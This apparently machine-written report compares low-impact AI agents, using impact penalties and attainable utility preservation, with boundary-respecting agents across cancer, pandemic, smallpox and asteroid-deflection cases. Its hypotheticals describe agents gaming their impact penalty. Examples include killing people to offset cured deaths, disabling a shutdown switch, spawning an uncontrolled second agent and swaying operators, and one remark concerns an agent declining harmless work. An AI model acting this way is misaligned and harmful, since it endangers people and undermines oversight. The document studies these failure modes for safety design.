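# What low-impact and boundary-respecting AI agents could accomplish on ambitious beneficial tasks

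## The two designs and how to compare them

An AI agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal. A capable agent with a simple goal may pursue it by means nobody wanted. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) give examples in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*. An agent told to make paperclips could seize the Earth's resources, one told to filter spam could shut down the internet, and one told to cure a person's cancer could kill her, since that destroys the cancer cells too. One remedy is to teach the agent everything people care about, which is a very large job. Two more modest proposals are meant to avoid most of that work.

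A low-impact agent pursues its task but is penalized for large changes to the world of any kind. A boundary-respecting agent may change anything outside the boundaries of people and other living or social systems, but needs their consent to cross those boundaries. The two would often behave alike on small tasks but differently on ambitious ones, because curing a disease, damming a river or deflecting an asteroid is a large change. How far penalties would block such projects, and boundaries would allow them, depends on how impact and boundaries are defined.

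### The low-impact agent

Armstrong and Levinstein write the agent's overall score as

U = u − μR

Here u is the task score, for instance how well the agent has cured the patient. R is the impact penalty, which grows with the size of the change the agent makes to the world. The weight μ sets how much is subtracted from the task score for each unit of impact. The designers have to choose μ, which is harder than it looks.

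The designers deliberately put a ceiling on u, low enough that the agent can get near it without extreme measures, and no ceiling on R. Suppose that u runs from 0 to 1 and that an agent which does nothing scores 0 on both terms. Any plan with R above 1/μ then scores below zero overall, however well it does the task, and the agent would do better to stay idle. The ceiling on u therefore makes the penalty act almost like a limit on R. If u had no ceiling, a plan to turn a continent into paperclips could raise u enough to outweigh any penalty.

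To measure a change, the agent needs a baseline to compare the world with. Armstrong and Levinstein choose the world in which nobody ever succeeded in switching the AI on. To make that world a real possibility, they imagine the start signal travelling along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal gets through, and ¬X is the event that it does not. The agent estimates the future given X and the future given ¬X, and R is some measure of the difference between them.

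One of their measures uses a list of millions or billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. R is the largest difference that the AI's presence makes to the probability of any combination of values for these facts. A difference between two probabilities cannot exceed 1, so in this version the penalty can be large only if μ is large. No single fact on the list matters much, but the hope is that an agent cannot gain great power without disturbing some of them. Only predictable effects count. If the AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who then tips a very close election because he had apricots instead of biscuits, its impact is still low, because nobody could have foreseen the result.

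R does not distinguish good changes from bad ones. Armstrong and Levinstein admit that people want low *negative* impact, but they see no way to define the negative part in advance, and they spend much of the paper on special arrangements that would let one chosen large effect through. Measuring the size of a change also requires human judgement. In *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, Naiff and Goel (2023) retell a case in which an agent realises that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and will shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Measured by displaced mass, killing every human being would be tiny by comparison. Somebody must therefore decide which changes matter, and that decision brings back some of the values that the design was supposed to avoid.

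The most developed impact penalty goes by another route. Attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced, measures how far an action changes what the agent could go on to achieve. The thought behind it is that a robot which breaks an expensive factory machine has damaged every goal for which the machine was useful, including the goal its designers really had in mind and failed to write down. The designers give the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which it does not pursue and uses only as a gauge. For each action it considers, the agent computes

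Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The symbol s stands for the present situation, a for the action and ∅ for doing nothing at this step. The index i runs over the auxiliary goals. Qᵢ(s, a) is the attainable value of goal i: the total future reward, with later rewards counting for a little less, that the agent could collect on that goal if it took action a now and pursued goal i as well as possible from then on. The agent adds up the changes, ignoring their sign. It then divides by the total it could attain by doing nothing, Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅), so that the units of the auxiliary goals drop out, and subtracts the result from its ordinary task reward r:

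r_AUP(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

The weight λ serves the same purpose as μ. For example, if three auxiliary goals are each worth 10 when the agent does nothing, and an action would change their values to 18, 14 and 7, the penalty is 8 + 4 + 3 = 15 and the scale is 30. With λ at 0.67, the default in the experiments of Turner and colleagues, the action reduces the agent's reward by 0.67 × 15/30, or about a third of a point. An agent that would gain a whole point from the task would still act.

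In that example, most of the penalty came from gains in the agent's abilities, which may seem perverse. Turner and colleagues defend penalizing gains with the case of an agent that is about to be switched off. If it disables the switch, it keeps its ability to pursue nearly any goal, whereas inaction would have left it unable to pursue any. A penalty on losses alone would allow this. AUP penalizes it, provided the agent looks far enough ahead to foresee the shutdown, because AUP penalizes gaining power even if the agent never uses it.

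AUP also changes the baseline. Suppose an agent earns its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt that carries it towards destruction. If the baseline is the world in which the agent never acted, the vase is broken in that world, so the agent has a reason to rescue the vase, collect the reward and put it back on the belt. Turner and colleagues therefore make a new comparison between acting and not acting at every step. Naiff and Goel point out that this creates a problem for a self-driving car halfway through a bend, where doing nothing means a crash. Despite these problems, the no-action world remains the usual point of comparison in this literature, according to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026).

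### What a boundary is

The other design comes mainly from a series of essays by the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch. He uses "boundary" to mean an approximate causal separation between the inside of a system and its surroundings. Lakin (2023), in *Boundaries / Membranes [technical]*, collects his examples: a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, the firewall around a computer network, and the border of a state. The word does not cover every rule or social norm that someone might want others to follow.

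Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, makes this exact by dividing the state of the whole world into four parts. For a person they are roughly these:

- the inside, V (he calls it the viscera): organs, brain, thoughts;
- the active surface, A, which the inside mostly controls: the voice, the moving hands;
- the passive surface, P, which the surroundings mostly control: the retina, the eardrum, the nerve endings in the skin;
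- the environment, E, which is everything else.

If the boundary were perfect, the environment would affect the inside only through P, and the inside would affect the environment only through A. In statistics, a Markov blanket is a set of variables that screens off one part of a system from the rest. Critch's full name for a boundary is an approximate directed Markov blanket, "directed" because it has separate channels for inputs and outputs.

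Real boundaries leak, and he measures the leaks with conditional mutual information. Mut(X; Y | Z) is the amount that Y would tell an observer about X if the observer already knew Z. It is zero when Y adds nothing. With t for the time step, the two leaks are

Infil = Aggₜ Mut((Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁); Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)

Exfil = Aggₜ Mut((Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁); Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ)

where Agg rolls the values for all time steps into one number, such as their average or their maximum. Infiltration is what the surroundings reveal about a person's next thoughts and acts beyond what her present inside, actions and senses already reveal. If a neighbour shouts a warning, the sound reaches her ear and works on her from there, so once the observer knows the state of the ear the neighbour adds nothing, and infiltration is zero. A sedative that someone injects while she sleeps changes her inside without going through her senses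 in any way that matters, and infiltration is high. Exfiltration is the same thing in the other direction. Speech goes out through the active surface and does not count, but a scanner that read her thoughts would.

The infiltration measure does not distinguish a lie from a warning, because a person hears both the same way. This gap matters for an AI that is good with words. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3b*, does treat it as a violation if an AI interferes with a person's perceptions in a way that weakens her ability to decide whether to correct the AI, so the rule he wants seems to be broader than the quantity he defined. A designer would also have to set a tolerance for leakage, since no living body has exactly zero, and Critch does not propose one.

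Critch's definition also requires that a system's inside and surface together make decisions that keep the system going, so a stone has no boundary in this sense. Crossing a boundary does not always violate it. In Critch's example, two paramecia, which are single-celled organisms, open their membranes to exchange DNA. Each one's own decision process is still running, and that process opens the membrane. Consent here means that a system opens its own boundary for a stated purpose. In *Boundaries-based security and AI safety approaches*, Allison Duettmann (2023) puts the resulting rule in causal terms, saying that an agent should use only the channels that the other party has opened from within.

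### "Enough" and "too much"

The boundary literature discusses impact penalties in a few places. In Part 3b, Critch pairs them with mild optimisation, the problem of building an agent that does not push its task further than necessary. Mild optimisation requires the agent to know when its work is "enough", and an impact penalty concerns when the work is "too much". Critch proposes that "enough" usually means enough to keep some living or life-supporting system going, such as enough food for a person, enough money for a business, or enough repairs that a highway does not damage the cars and people on it. "Too much" often means violating such a system's boundary, such as by encroaching on someone's privacy or freedom, moving money between companies without permission, or destroying a beautiful park to build a road.

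Encultured AI, a start-up that Critch helped to plan, likewise claimed in its August 2022 announcement that attempts to limit AI's harm by "minimizing side effects" can often be restated, more specifically, as respecting boundaries. The two statements are therefore not independent, and neither comes with a proof or a test. The qualifier "often" also matters in cases such as the loss of the moon. Naiff and Goel observe that people would call the moon's disappearance a high-impact event even if they cared nothing for the moon itself, because so much else depends on it. An impact penalty would count the loss at once, but the moon lies inside nobody's boundary, so applying a boundary rule would require tracing the consequences until they reached the inside of some living system. Klassen and colleagues (2022) take an intermediate position in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*. They keep the idea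 of a side effect but define the bad ones by what they do to the agency of other agents in the same environment.

The designs also differ in how they restrain the agent. Under U = u − μR, the agent weighs its impact against the task. Critch thinks it is a mistake to combine goal and scope into one score, because a scope restricts how the work is done as well as how it turns out. His example is an electrician whose goal is to fix the wiring and whose scope is the wiring, on the days when the householder lets him in. Hacking the thermostat to send e-mails from the householder's account would be outside that scope, even though the thermostat is electrical.

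### A crater and a diary

Suppose an agent wants to make a product. It finds an empty crater that nobody owns or uses and turns it into a factory. Then it enters a house at night, reads a private diary, puts it back and never uses what it read.

A low-impact agent would incur a large penalty for building the factory. The crater stays empty in the baseline, so adding roads, heat, light and a flow of goods would change a long list of facts about the world. AUP would instead penalize the agent because having a factory lets it do better on many auxiliary goals. If the factory were useless to the agent, the AUP penalty would be much smaller, although the crater would have changed just as much. Naiff and Goel call measures of this kind indexical because they track the agent's own abilities. They describe a resulting loophole, in which the agent creates a second agent that it does not control and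 whose growing power does not show up in the first agent's score.

For the boundary-respecting agent the factory costs nothing. The crater has no inside and makes no decisions, so there is nobody whose consent the agent could ask for. It is unclaimed territory. (The park in Critch's list shows that people may disagree about which places qualify.)

The diary case reverses the verdicts. Moving one book and putting it back changes almost none of a billion facts, and reading it adds almost nothing to what the agent can do unless it contains something like a bank password. The low-impact agent's penalty is close to zero, so it would read the diary for even a slight advantage in its task. The boundary-respecting agent is not allowed to read it, because it would be entering a house that nobody opened to it and the writer's thoughts would get out without her choosing to release them. This assumes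 that the boundary is drawn around the household. If it is drawn at the writer's skin, the diary is already part of the environment, since she put the ink there herself. Encultured AI lists homes and offices among the boundaries that people maintain, which supports the wider boundary, but the mathematics does not determine where to draw it.

Neither design deals well with omissions. In a comment on *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), a reader imagines an AI that takes over the whole economy, waits until people have forgotten how to run it, and then stops maintaining the machines. People starve even though the AI has crossed no boundary. AUP's step-by-step baseline wouldn't penalize the AI for stopping maintenance either, because doing nothing always carries a penalty of zero. A low-impact agent would be safer only because the penalty should have kept it from taking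 over the economy in the first place.

### Three tests for each task

Both designs are mostly proposals. Turner and colleagues ran AUP agents in small simulated worlds, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on their method by replacing the fixed λ with a weight that adjusts during use. But Naiff and Goel conclude that even the definition of low impact is unsettled, and Critch's essays define infiltration and exfiltration without a working agent that computes them. The closest equivalent in everyday use is a cruder control, the authorised scope. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) counts 16 production systems that let a user set which tools, files and networks an agent may touch. Such a scope protects whatever the user thought to list, but it protects other people's boundaries only by chance or if the user thought to include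 them. For now, we therefore have to judge what either design could accomplish on a grand task mostly by reasoning from the definitions, and three tests make that reasoning comparable across tasks.

*Is the task done?* The task is done only if the intended outcome happens, such as the patient recovering or the asteroid missing Earth. An agent that gives people a useful document and leaves the rest to them may still pass, if they can finish the job and the agent's design allows it to provide the document.

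*Is decisive action possible?* That is, may the agent itself take one large step that settles the matter in the time available? Medical research can advance through thousands of small contributions, each with its own permission, but an object on course for the Earth must be stopped before a fixed date.

*Would the design survive competition?* A constrained agent may do less or cost more than an unconstrained one, which would give rivals a reason to deploy the unconstrained kind. Naiff and Goel openly accept part of this disadvantage. They would rather have an agent overestimate its impact than underestimate it, so the agent will sometimes decline harmless work. For a boundary-respecting agent, the disadvantage depends on whom the work affects. There is none in the empty crater, but a project that needs the agreement of ten thousand households could spend years seeking it.

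## Curing cancer and stopping a pandemic

A common example in writing on low-impact agents is a request to cure cancer while changing as little else as possible. Cancer kills about ten million people a year, so a cure would lower death rates, reduce hospitals' income, and make the world's population larger than it would otherwise have been. R includes all of these differences from the baseline, wanted or not, so the penalty grows with the agent's success.

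### Holding the death rate constant

The agent can cure everybody's cancer and still reduce the penalty by then killing enough people in other ways to bring the world's annual deaths back to the baseline number. Researchers call this an offsetting action. Putting the rescued vase back on the conveyor belt was a smaller example.

An example with invented numbers shows how strong the incentive is. The ordinary cure has a task score u of 1 and an impact R of 10, and the cure with offsetting deaths has the same task score but an impact of 1. The overall score U = u − μR then depends on μ as follows.

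| Plan | u | R | U at μ = 0.09 | U at μ = 0.2 | U at μ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cure | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | −1 | −14 |
| Cure plus offsetting deaths | 1 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.8 | −0.5 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary cure beats doing nothing at μ = 0.09 but not at μ = 0.2, and the agent chooses the killings at both settings. Both cures earn the same task score, but the one with the killings has a smaller R, so it scores 9μ higher for any positive μ. Raising μ widens this gap, and above μ = 1 the agent does nothing.

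The offsetting plan has an impact of 1 if we assume that the agent's list of facts includes the number of deaths but little about who dies. If the designers added names to the list, killing ten million strangers would raise the penalty instead of lowering it. But the agent could still keep the penalty low by curing each patient's tumour and stopping her heart on the day the tumour would have killed her.

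The obvious fix is to exempt the cure's effects from the penalty, but this would exempt catastrophic effects as well as ordinary ones. The agent would no longer be penalized when patients notice they are well or hospitals lose income, so it would have no reason to undo either. Suppose, though, that it releases a self-replicating organism that destroys tumours and then keeps multiplying until it has consumed much of the biosphere. That destruction is also an effect of the cure, so it is exempt too. If an ordinary drug has R = 10 and the organism has R = 1,000, the exemption brings both values close to zero, and both plans score about 1. If the organism also reaches patients in remote villages whom the drug would miss, the agent prefers the organism.

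People can easily tell these consequences apart because they want one and dread the other. But an agent that drew the same distinction would need the knowledge of human values that the penalty was meant to replace. A more abstract rule might exempt only the effects that nearly every cure for cancer would have. Nearly every cure leaves patients aware that they have recovered, and very few consume the biosphere. But typical effects can still be bad. Someone who asks an agent to shut down a nuclear plant wants it to err on the side of releasing no radioactivity, even if a typical shutdown would release some. Many cancer drugs make patients very ill, so under this rule the agent might treat severe illness as an exempt side effect.

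A narrower arrangement could work, in which the designers write a short list of permitted effects, such as patients feeling healthier and a larger population using more resources, and the agent keeps everything else small. Alternatively, they could use R as an alarm, with the agent sorting the effects of its plan by size and asking its operators about each large one before acting. Either way, a low-impact agent could deliver a cure, but only because people had reviewed and approved the large effect. An agent that plans across many tasks would also benefit from operators who approve too readily, so the designers would have to make sure that it does not try to influence its operators.

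Attainable utility preservation (AUP) removes part of the problem. With its step-by-step baseline, patients who are already well would stay well if the agent now did nothing, so killing them no longer brings the agent closer to the baseline. AUP also does not penalize saving lives as such. Building a large laboratory and collecting the records of millions of patients would be penalized because it would increase the agent's abilities, whereas giving a hospital a formula might incur little penalty. In theory, this makes AUP better suited to medical research than a penalty based on a billion facts, but nobody has tried it on anything similar.

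### Choosing μ

Armstrong and Levinstein consider a simple procedure for choosing μ. The designers start with a value so large that the AI does nothing, then lower it step by step until the AI does something useful. With the numbers above, the first plan the AI prefers to doing nothing is the cure with offsetting deaths, which it chooses once μ is just below 1. It prefers the ordinary cure to doing nothing only once μ is below 0.1, and by then it has already carried out the first plan.

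Even if someone found a way to exclude offsetting, the procedure would depend on how well R separates good plans from bad ones. Suppose two cures remain. A careful one has u = 0.95 and R = 10. A careless one reaches a few more patients and has u = 1. If the careless cure has R = 100, the agent does nothing while μ is above 0.095, chooses the careful cure between 0.095 and about 0.0006, and chooses the careless one below that, so the designers have a wide range of safe values to aim for. But if R misses most of what is wrong with the careless cure and gives it a score of only 10.2, the agent does nothing while μ is above 0.098 and chooses the careless cure at every value below that. Designers who lower μ would then go from an idle agent to a dangerous one, because the agent never chooses the careful cure.

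Armstrong and Levinstein warn of this kind of jump. They imagine designers lowering μ through a million steps without any result, then passing the safe range entirely on the next step. Their deeper worry is that in many cases a safe range may not exist. If it is clear that the AI has done something, people will report and comment on it, and the news could affect AI development, economic policy and even philosophy. The AI can predict some of this, so its only options may be to do nothing or to have a large impact. A cure for cancer would be among the most noticeable things an AI could do.

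When Armstrong and Levinstein describe a low-impact AI that works as intended, they picture it killing a few cancer cells. Such an agent might treat one patient in a hospital that treats hundreds, because her recovery would hardly stand out. It could also help to find a drug that human researchers were about to find anyway, since the baseline would then contain the same drug a few months later. The penalty is largest for the cures that people would never have found without the agent. (Armstrong and Levinstein have devices for letting one large effect through, but these suit a single well-defined act, such as aiming a laser at an asteroid.)

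### Shah's objection and Turner's reply

In an online discussion with Alex Turner when AUP was new, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah said he believed, more generally, that no impact measure could be value-free, safe and useful at once. A value-free measure does not depend on what people care about, a safe one prevents every catastrophic plan, and a useful one leaves the agent able to do the work people want from it.

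The cancer example fits this claim well. The plain penalty is value-free, but it either blocks the cure or rewards the killings. Exempting everything that follows from the cure makes the agent useful again but also permits the self-replicating organism. A list of approved effects might make the agent both safe and useful, but people have to write that list according to their values.

Shah supported the claim with cases of his own. One was a penalty of 2 on every course of action except doing nothing, for a task whose score cannot exceed 1, so the agent will provably stay idle. Yet the penalty satisfies nearly all the criteria Turner had proposed for a good impact measure, which shows that the criteria did not require the agent to be able to do anything. In another case, if people had cared enormously that no machine should ever beat them at the board game Go, building AlphaGo would have been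 a catastrophe, although it changed very little in the world by any neutral measure. In a case closer to medicine, he suspected that AUP either could not let an agent design a robot to care for the elderly or would also permit some catastrophic plan for another goal, partly because people might learn enough from the robot's design to build a dangerous AI.

Turner replied that nobody had yet named a goal that AUP could not pursue in a low-impact way. The objections so far had ruled out particular methods of reaching a goal, so another method might still work. He had also not seen a convincing example of a terrible outcome with a low impact on any neutral measure. More generally, he distrusted claims that something can never be done. In his about two months of work on AUP, several problems that had looked impossible had turned out to be solvable.

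He also noted that AUP can respond to people's wishes without being taught any values. If people would switch the agent off for carrying out a plan they dislike, the plan reduces what the agent can later achieve, so AUP penalizes it. Shah thought this helped, but only when people can react in time and their reaction affects the agent. He also argued that if AUP relied mainly on people's approval, it would no longer be value-free. He admitted that he had no proof of his claim, and ended by calling on anyone who proposes an impact measure to explain why the argument does not apply to it.

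Public approval of a cancer cure would help less than Turner's reply suggests, because AUP penalizes a change regardless of its sign. If a grateful public gave the agent more computers and authority, the agent's penalty would rise, just as it would if an angry public switched the agent off. The example therefore supports Shah's argument against measures like those Armstrong and Levinstein propose, where each repair sacrifices one of the three properties. It doesn't settle the question for AUP, because nobody knows how large the penalty on a cure would be.

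### A disease inside the boundary

A boundary-respecting agent has no reason to hold the death rate constant, since a death rate does not lie inside anybody's boundary. Killing people to offset a cure would also be one of the clearest possible boundary crossings. The best-known remark about boundaries and cancer is nevertheless pessimistic, and comes from David Dalrymple, known as Davidad, who proposed a large AI safety plan in which boundaries supply most of the safety rules. (He has since turned to a different approach, according to *Alignment with Awakening*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.) *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023) reports his view that people probably could not use the planned system to "make sure people don't die of cancer". A cancer grows inside the person's Markov blanket, so treating it would conflict with preserving her boundary.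 He thought the system would work against deaths from violence or pandemics. He accepted the limit because he wanted the rules to prevent human extinction and similar catastrophes, and he did not think that required much ethics.

To "make sure" that nobody dies of cancer, an agent would have to treat people who refuse treatment. But Davidad's other statements suggest that a boundary-respecting agent could offer a cure to people who want one.

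*What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (Lakin and davidad, 2024) discusses a patient who agrees to let a surgeon cut out a tumour. An overzealous protector of boundaries would stop the blade at her skin, and she could not overrule it. Davidad therefore wants "boundary protocols", which would let people open their boundaries to others. He credits Critch with the idea and says that he does not see how to fill in the mathematics. Critch's infiltration formula illustrates the gap because it has no term for consent. A scalpel, like the sedative, makes infiltration high whether or not the patient signed a consent form, so a designer has to add her agreement as a separate rule.

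Surgery is also hard to reconcile with the idea of consent that Critch takes from the paramecia, because a patient under general anaesthetic decided beforehand and cannot change her mind during the operation. For surgery to count as consensual, her earlier decision must remain valid while she is unconscious, and it must permit removing the tumour but not, for example, a healthy kidney.

A reader of *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* objected that surgeons rightly intrude on their patients, so no simple rule against intrusion can be the whole of ethics. The reply was that there is no conflict if the patient has consented, although consent does not excuse every boundary crossing. That answers the objection for an adult who can talk to her doctor, but the reply gave no test for when consent is enough.

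### Leaving the treatment to others

An agent could do most of the work on a cure without touching a patient. It could read published research, simulate molecules and run experiments in a laboratory that its owners have given it. It would need permission to read private medical records and volunteers for clinical trials. Once the drug was approved, doctors would give it to patients who asked for it. Drug companies already need most of these permissions, so the boundary rule would put the agent at little disadvantage against a competitor that obeyed the law. A low-impact agent would be at a much greater disadvantage, since a company that wanted to sell a cure would have to approve its largest effects one by one or use a different agent.

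Even in laboratory work, it matters whose boundaries count. Critch's list of boundaries includes cell membranes, and a tumour cell maintains itself as well as any other cell, so a drug that kills it breaks a boundary. In the dialogue with Lakin, Davidad says he mainly means the boundaries of beings that matter morally, which are humans above all and, to some degree, animals and plants. The agent may therefore kill tumour cells, but it is much less clear how many laboratory mice it may use.

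In the comments on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* (2024), Davidad proposed a more exact definition of piercing a boundary. It compares two models of a person. In the simpler model, the outside world affects her only through the usual channels, such as her senses. The richer model also allows other routes. An action pierces her boundary if it makes the simpler model predict worse than the richer one. Ordinary speech does not do this, but a sound loud enough to damage her body would.

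He then applied the idea to a reader's test cases. Giving someone resources is probably not a violation, as long as the resources are within the normal range and the person has the usual control over whether to accept them. A drug on a pharmacy shelf seems to meet that condition. Keeping a cure from a dying person is definitely not a violation, because Davidad does not count failing to help as an effect on the person. The boundary rule therefore permits an agent to cure cancer but never requires it to. An agent that had already discovered the drug could keep it secret without breaking the rule, unless its task required sharing it. Another reader asked whether withholding the cure would still not be a violation if the disease was about to destroy the boundary and the cure would save it. On Davidad's account it would still not be one, because the disease and the agent are separate causes.

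A critic in the same discussion doubted that boundaries help in such cases. The critic argued that if the boundary includes a person's whole state, people cross one another's boundaries all the time, and the rule becomes a theory of implied consent with the word "membrane" added. The criticism has some force in a hospital, where the patient's consent settles most of the hard questions. But an agent can still use the boundary to determine when it has to ask. For example, a chemist needs a patient's permission to inject two compounds into them, but not to mix the compounds in a flask.

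Patients who cannot consent are a harder problem. A toddler with leukaemia does not understand a consent form, and a person with advanced dementia may no longer understand one. An essay from the Prindle Institute notes that the law recognises that a mentally incapacitated person cannot validly consent to certain decisions. Medicine instead relies on parents, guardians, instructions that patients wrote earlier, and a presumption that an unconscious person in an emergency would want help. In none of these cases does the patient open their own boundary, so a strict boundary-respecting agent would have to leave the toddler untreated. Letting her parents decide would mean adding a piece of family law to the agent's rule. The agent avoids the problem if it only supplies the drug, because doctors and parents then decide whether to treat her.

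Whether the agent has then cured cancer depends on what people wanted from it. It could provide a treatment that ends the disease for nearly everyone who accepts it, which passes the first test from the previous section. It could not end cancer in one decisive step, because millions of patients would each have to agree to treatment. This limit matters little for cancer, since one patient's refusal does not give anyone else the disease.

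### A disease from outside

With an infectious disease, one person's refusal can harm others. Davidad's optimism about pandemics seems to rest on the fact that a virus has to enter the body, whereas a tumour arises inside it. An agent can defend the body's boundary from the outside by cleaning the air in public buildings or stopping someone from releasing an engineered virus.

The contrast between cancer and pandemics is not sharp. Tobacco smoke, sunlight and some viruses cause cancer, so protecting people from outside influences would prevent many tumours too. Vaccines act inside the body, as cancer drugs do, yet *Protecting agent boundaries* (2024) includes faster and better vaccines, along with personal antibody printers, among the ways to strengthen people's own defences. Viruses are also hard to classify at the level of single cells. A reader of *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing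 "safety"* pointed out that viruses generally enter a cell because it lets them in, much as it lets in nutrients, and not by breaking through its membrane. It is hard to explain why only the virus violates the cell's boundary without mentioning what is good for the cell. That is a difficulty for Critch, who wanted boundaries to be more fundamental than preferences. A whole person is an easier case, because she can say that she wants a meal and does not want an infection.

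It is also unclear what Davidad wants the agent to do about boundaries. The agent might simply avoid crossing them itself, but *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* (2023) describes him as envisaging an AI that minimises boundary violations among its citizens, whoever commits them. The post disagrees with that design, and an epidemic shows why it is dangerous. Suppose a woman refuses a vaccine and would infect five other people. If each infection counts as a violation, an agent that minimises violations would vaccinate her by force, because that one violation prevents five. An agent that only avoids committing violations would leave her alone and protect the other five in some other way.

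To "make sure" that nobody dies in a pandemic, an agent would probably need either the minimising rule or a lot of luck in getting people to cooperate. The reply to the surgeon objection raised the same choice when discussing killing Hitler in 1940. It suggested that the theory might have to minimise net violations, but backed away because this was too close to utilitarianism, the view that the best act is the one with the best total result. This report uses the stricter rule for its boundary-respecting agent, which makes the promise about pandemics weaker than it first appears.

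### Smallpox

The eradication of smallpox shows how much this difference would matter. When the World Health Organization (WHO) stepped up its campaign in 1967, the disease was still killing around two million people a year. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Later in the campaign, health workers searched for new cases, isolated the patients, and vaccinated the people around them to stop the virus from spreading. In India they searched whole states house by house.

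A low-impact agent could not have led this effort without special permission. Millions of people who died in its baseline would be alive, and it would have the same incentive to offset their survival as with cancer. Acting early in an outbreak would not easily have avoided the problem. Suppose the agent's task is to contain a small cluster of cases, and the only fact on its list is whether an epidemic follows. Containing a cluster with a 1 per cent chance of becoming an epidemic changes that probability by 0.01, while containing one with a 90 per cent chance changes it by 0.9 and incurs a penalty ninety times as large. For the same task score, the agent would be more willing to contain the cluster that was probably harmless.

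Under AUP, the agent could have advised the campaign more easily than it could have run it. Publishing a better method for storing vaccine might have changed the agent's own abilities very little, but running a network of thousands of health workers, with vaccine stocks and detailed information about every village, would have increased them enormously.

A boundary-respecting agent could have done most of the campaign's work. It could have made the vaccine, trained vaccinators, paid rewards for reporting cases, and vaccinated everyone who agreed. It could also have searched house to house wherever people opened the door. Isolating patients is more doubtful. The campaign posted guards at some patients' homes to keep the disease from spreading. Davidad was asked whether enclosing a person's house in concrete while she is inside violates her boundaries. He thought it probably does, because people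 can normally walk out into the street. A guard who doesn't let a patient leave takes away the same freedom, so the agent would have needed the patient's agreement to stay at home. It could have made agreeing easier by bringing food and paying lost wages.

A boundary-respecting agent could not have taken part in the forced smallpox vaccinations. The historian Paul Greenough has documented how WHO doctors in India and Bangladesh intimidated local health officials and used coercion to contain the last smallpox outbreaks between 1973 and 1975. Lawrence Brilliant, an American doctor who worked on the campaign, described a night raid on a family in an Indian village. A vaccinator broke through the door of their hut, and when the husband chased him out with an axe, doctors and policemen pinned the man to the ground and vaccinated him. The team crossed the boundary of the family's home, and then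 of the man's body after he had clearly refused.

Nobody can know whether the campaign would have succeeded without such raids, but it could probably have tolerated a fair number of refusals. An outbreak shrinks once the immune share of the population exceeds 1 − 1/R₀, where R₀ is the number of people one patient infects when nobody is immune, because each patient then infects fewer than one other person on average. If R₀ is five, the threshold is four in five people, so almost a fifth of the population could refuse without keeping the disease alive, provided they were spread evenly. In practice, refusals cluster in families and religious communities, and the virus can survive in a village where half the people have refused. A boundary-respecting agent could still vaccinate willing people around the village, but that is slower, and some people in the village would probably die in the meantime.

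The agent could also have tried to change people's minds. Davidad considers persuasion a weak point of the boundaries concept, and gives advertising as an example. One option he has suggested is to forbid autonomous superhuman systems from sending people any meaningful messages. That would protect villagers from manipulation, but also stop the agent from asking for their consent. Human health workers would have to do all the explaining and asking, as they did in the 1970s.

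Finally, a designer would have to decide whose permission counted. The Indian government had consented by inviting WHO into the country and supporting the campaign, but the man with the axe had not. Critch's examples of boundaries include a national border and a person's skin, and his definition does not rank them. If the state's consent were enough, the agent could have joined the raid. If each person had to consent, a government that wanted to end an outbreak quickly would have a reason to use a less scrupulous agent, and in an emergency many of its citizens might support that choice.

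## Deflecting an asteroid

Unlike curing cancer, deflecting an asteroid requires decisive action. Armstrong and Levinstein use this case to ask how a low-impact AI could produce a large result. They suppose that a correctly aimed laser could deflect the asteroid, and they accept that a single low-impact AI would not aim it. The asteroid hits the Earth in the baseline, so a successful shot would change the world enormously, and the penalty for that change would outweigh any reward for the task.

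### Alice and Bob

Their remedy is to split the job between two AIs. Alice supplies the x-coordinate for the laser and Bob supplies the y-coordinate. Each has its own start signal with a small chance of failing. X is the event that Alice comes on, and Y is the event that Bob does. The designers define Alice's score so that it depends only on what happens in worlds where Bob is off. There, Alice earns a reward for the correct x-coordinate and pays the usual penalty for impact. If Bob is on, Alice gets the same constant score c whatever happens. Alice's expected score is then

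E[U] = P(Y) · c + P(¬Y) · E[u − μR | ¬Y]

As long as Alice cannot affect Bob's start signal, the first term is the same for every plan, so only the second term affects Alice's choice. Even if Alice is 99.9 per cent sure that Bob is on, it plans as if Bob were off.

Suppose Bob is off. Nobody supplies the y-coordinate, so the laser misses and the asteroid hits Earth, just as it would have if Alice had been off too. Giving the right x-coordinate therefore has almost no impact, and it earns Alice the full task score. Bob gives the right y-coordinate for the same reason. If each start signal fails one time in a thousand, both AIs are on about 99.8 per cent of the time, and when they are, the laser gets both coordinates and hits the asteroid.

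The penalty still restrains both AIs in other ways. If Alice hid a computer virus in its answer or copied itself onto other machines, it would change the world even with Bob off, and its score would fall. But the penalty doesn't cover harm that occurs only when both AIs are on. That includes any harm from where the asteroid goes after the laser hits it, because the laser misses in all the worlds that affect their scores. The designers therefore have to account for the asteroid's path when they define a "correct" coordinate. If their definition allowed a push that was too weak, the asteroid could land on a different country, and neither AI would have any reason to prevent it.

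The scheme also fails if Alice and Bob can observe each other. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine them as robots that move around and meet. Alice must then plan for a world in which Bob is off, even while watching Bob move. In such a world, perhaps someone is moving Bob's body by remote control or Alice's cameras are faulty. Alice would choose a plan that suited these explanations, and nobody can predict what it would be.

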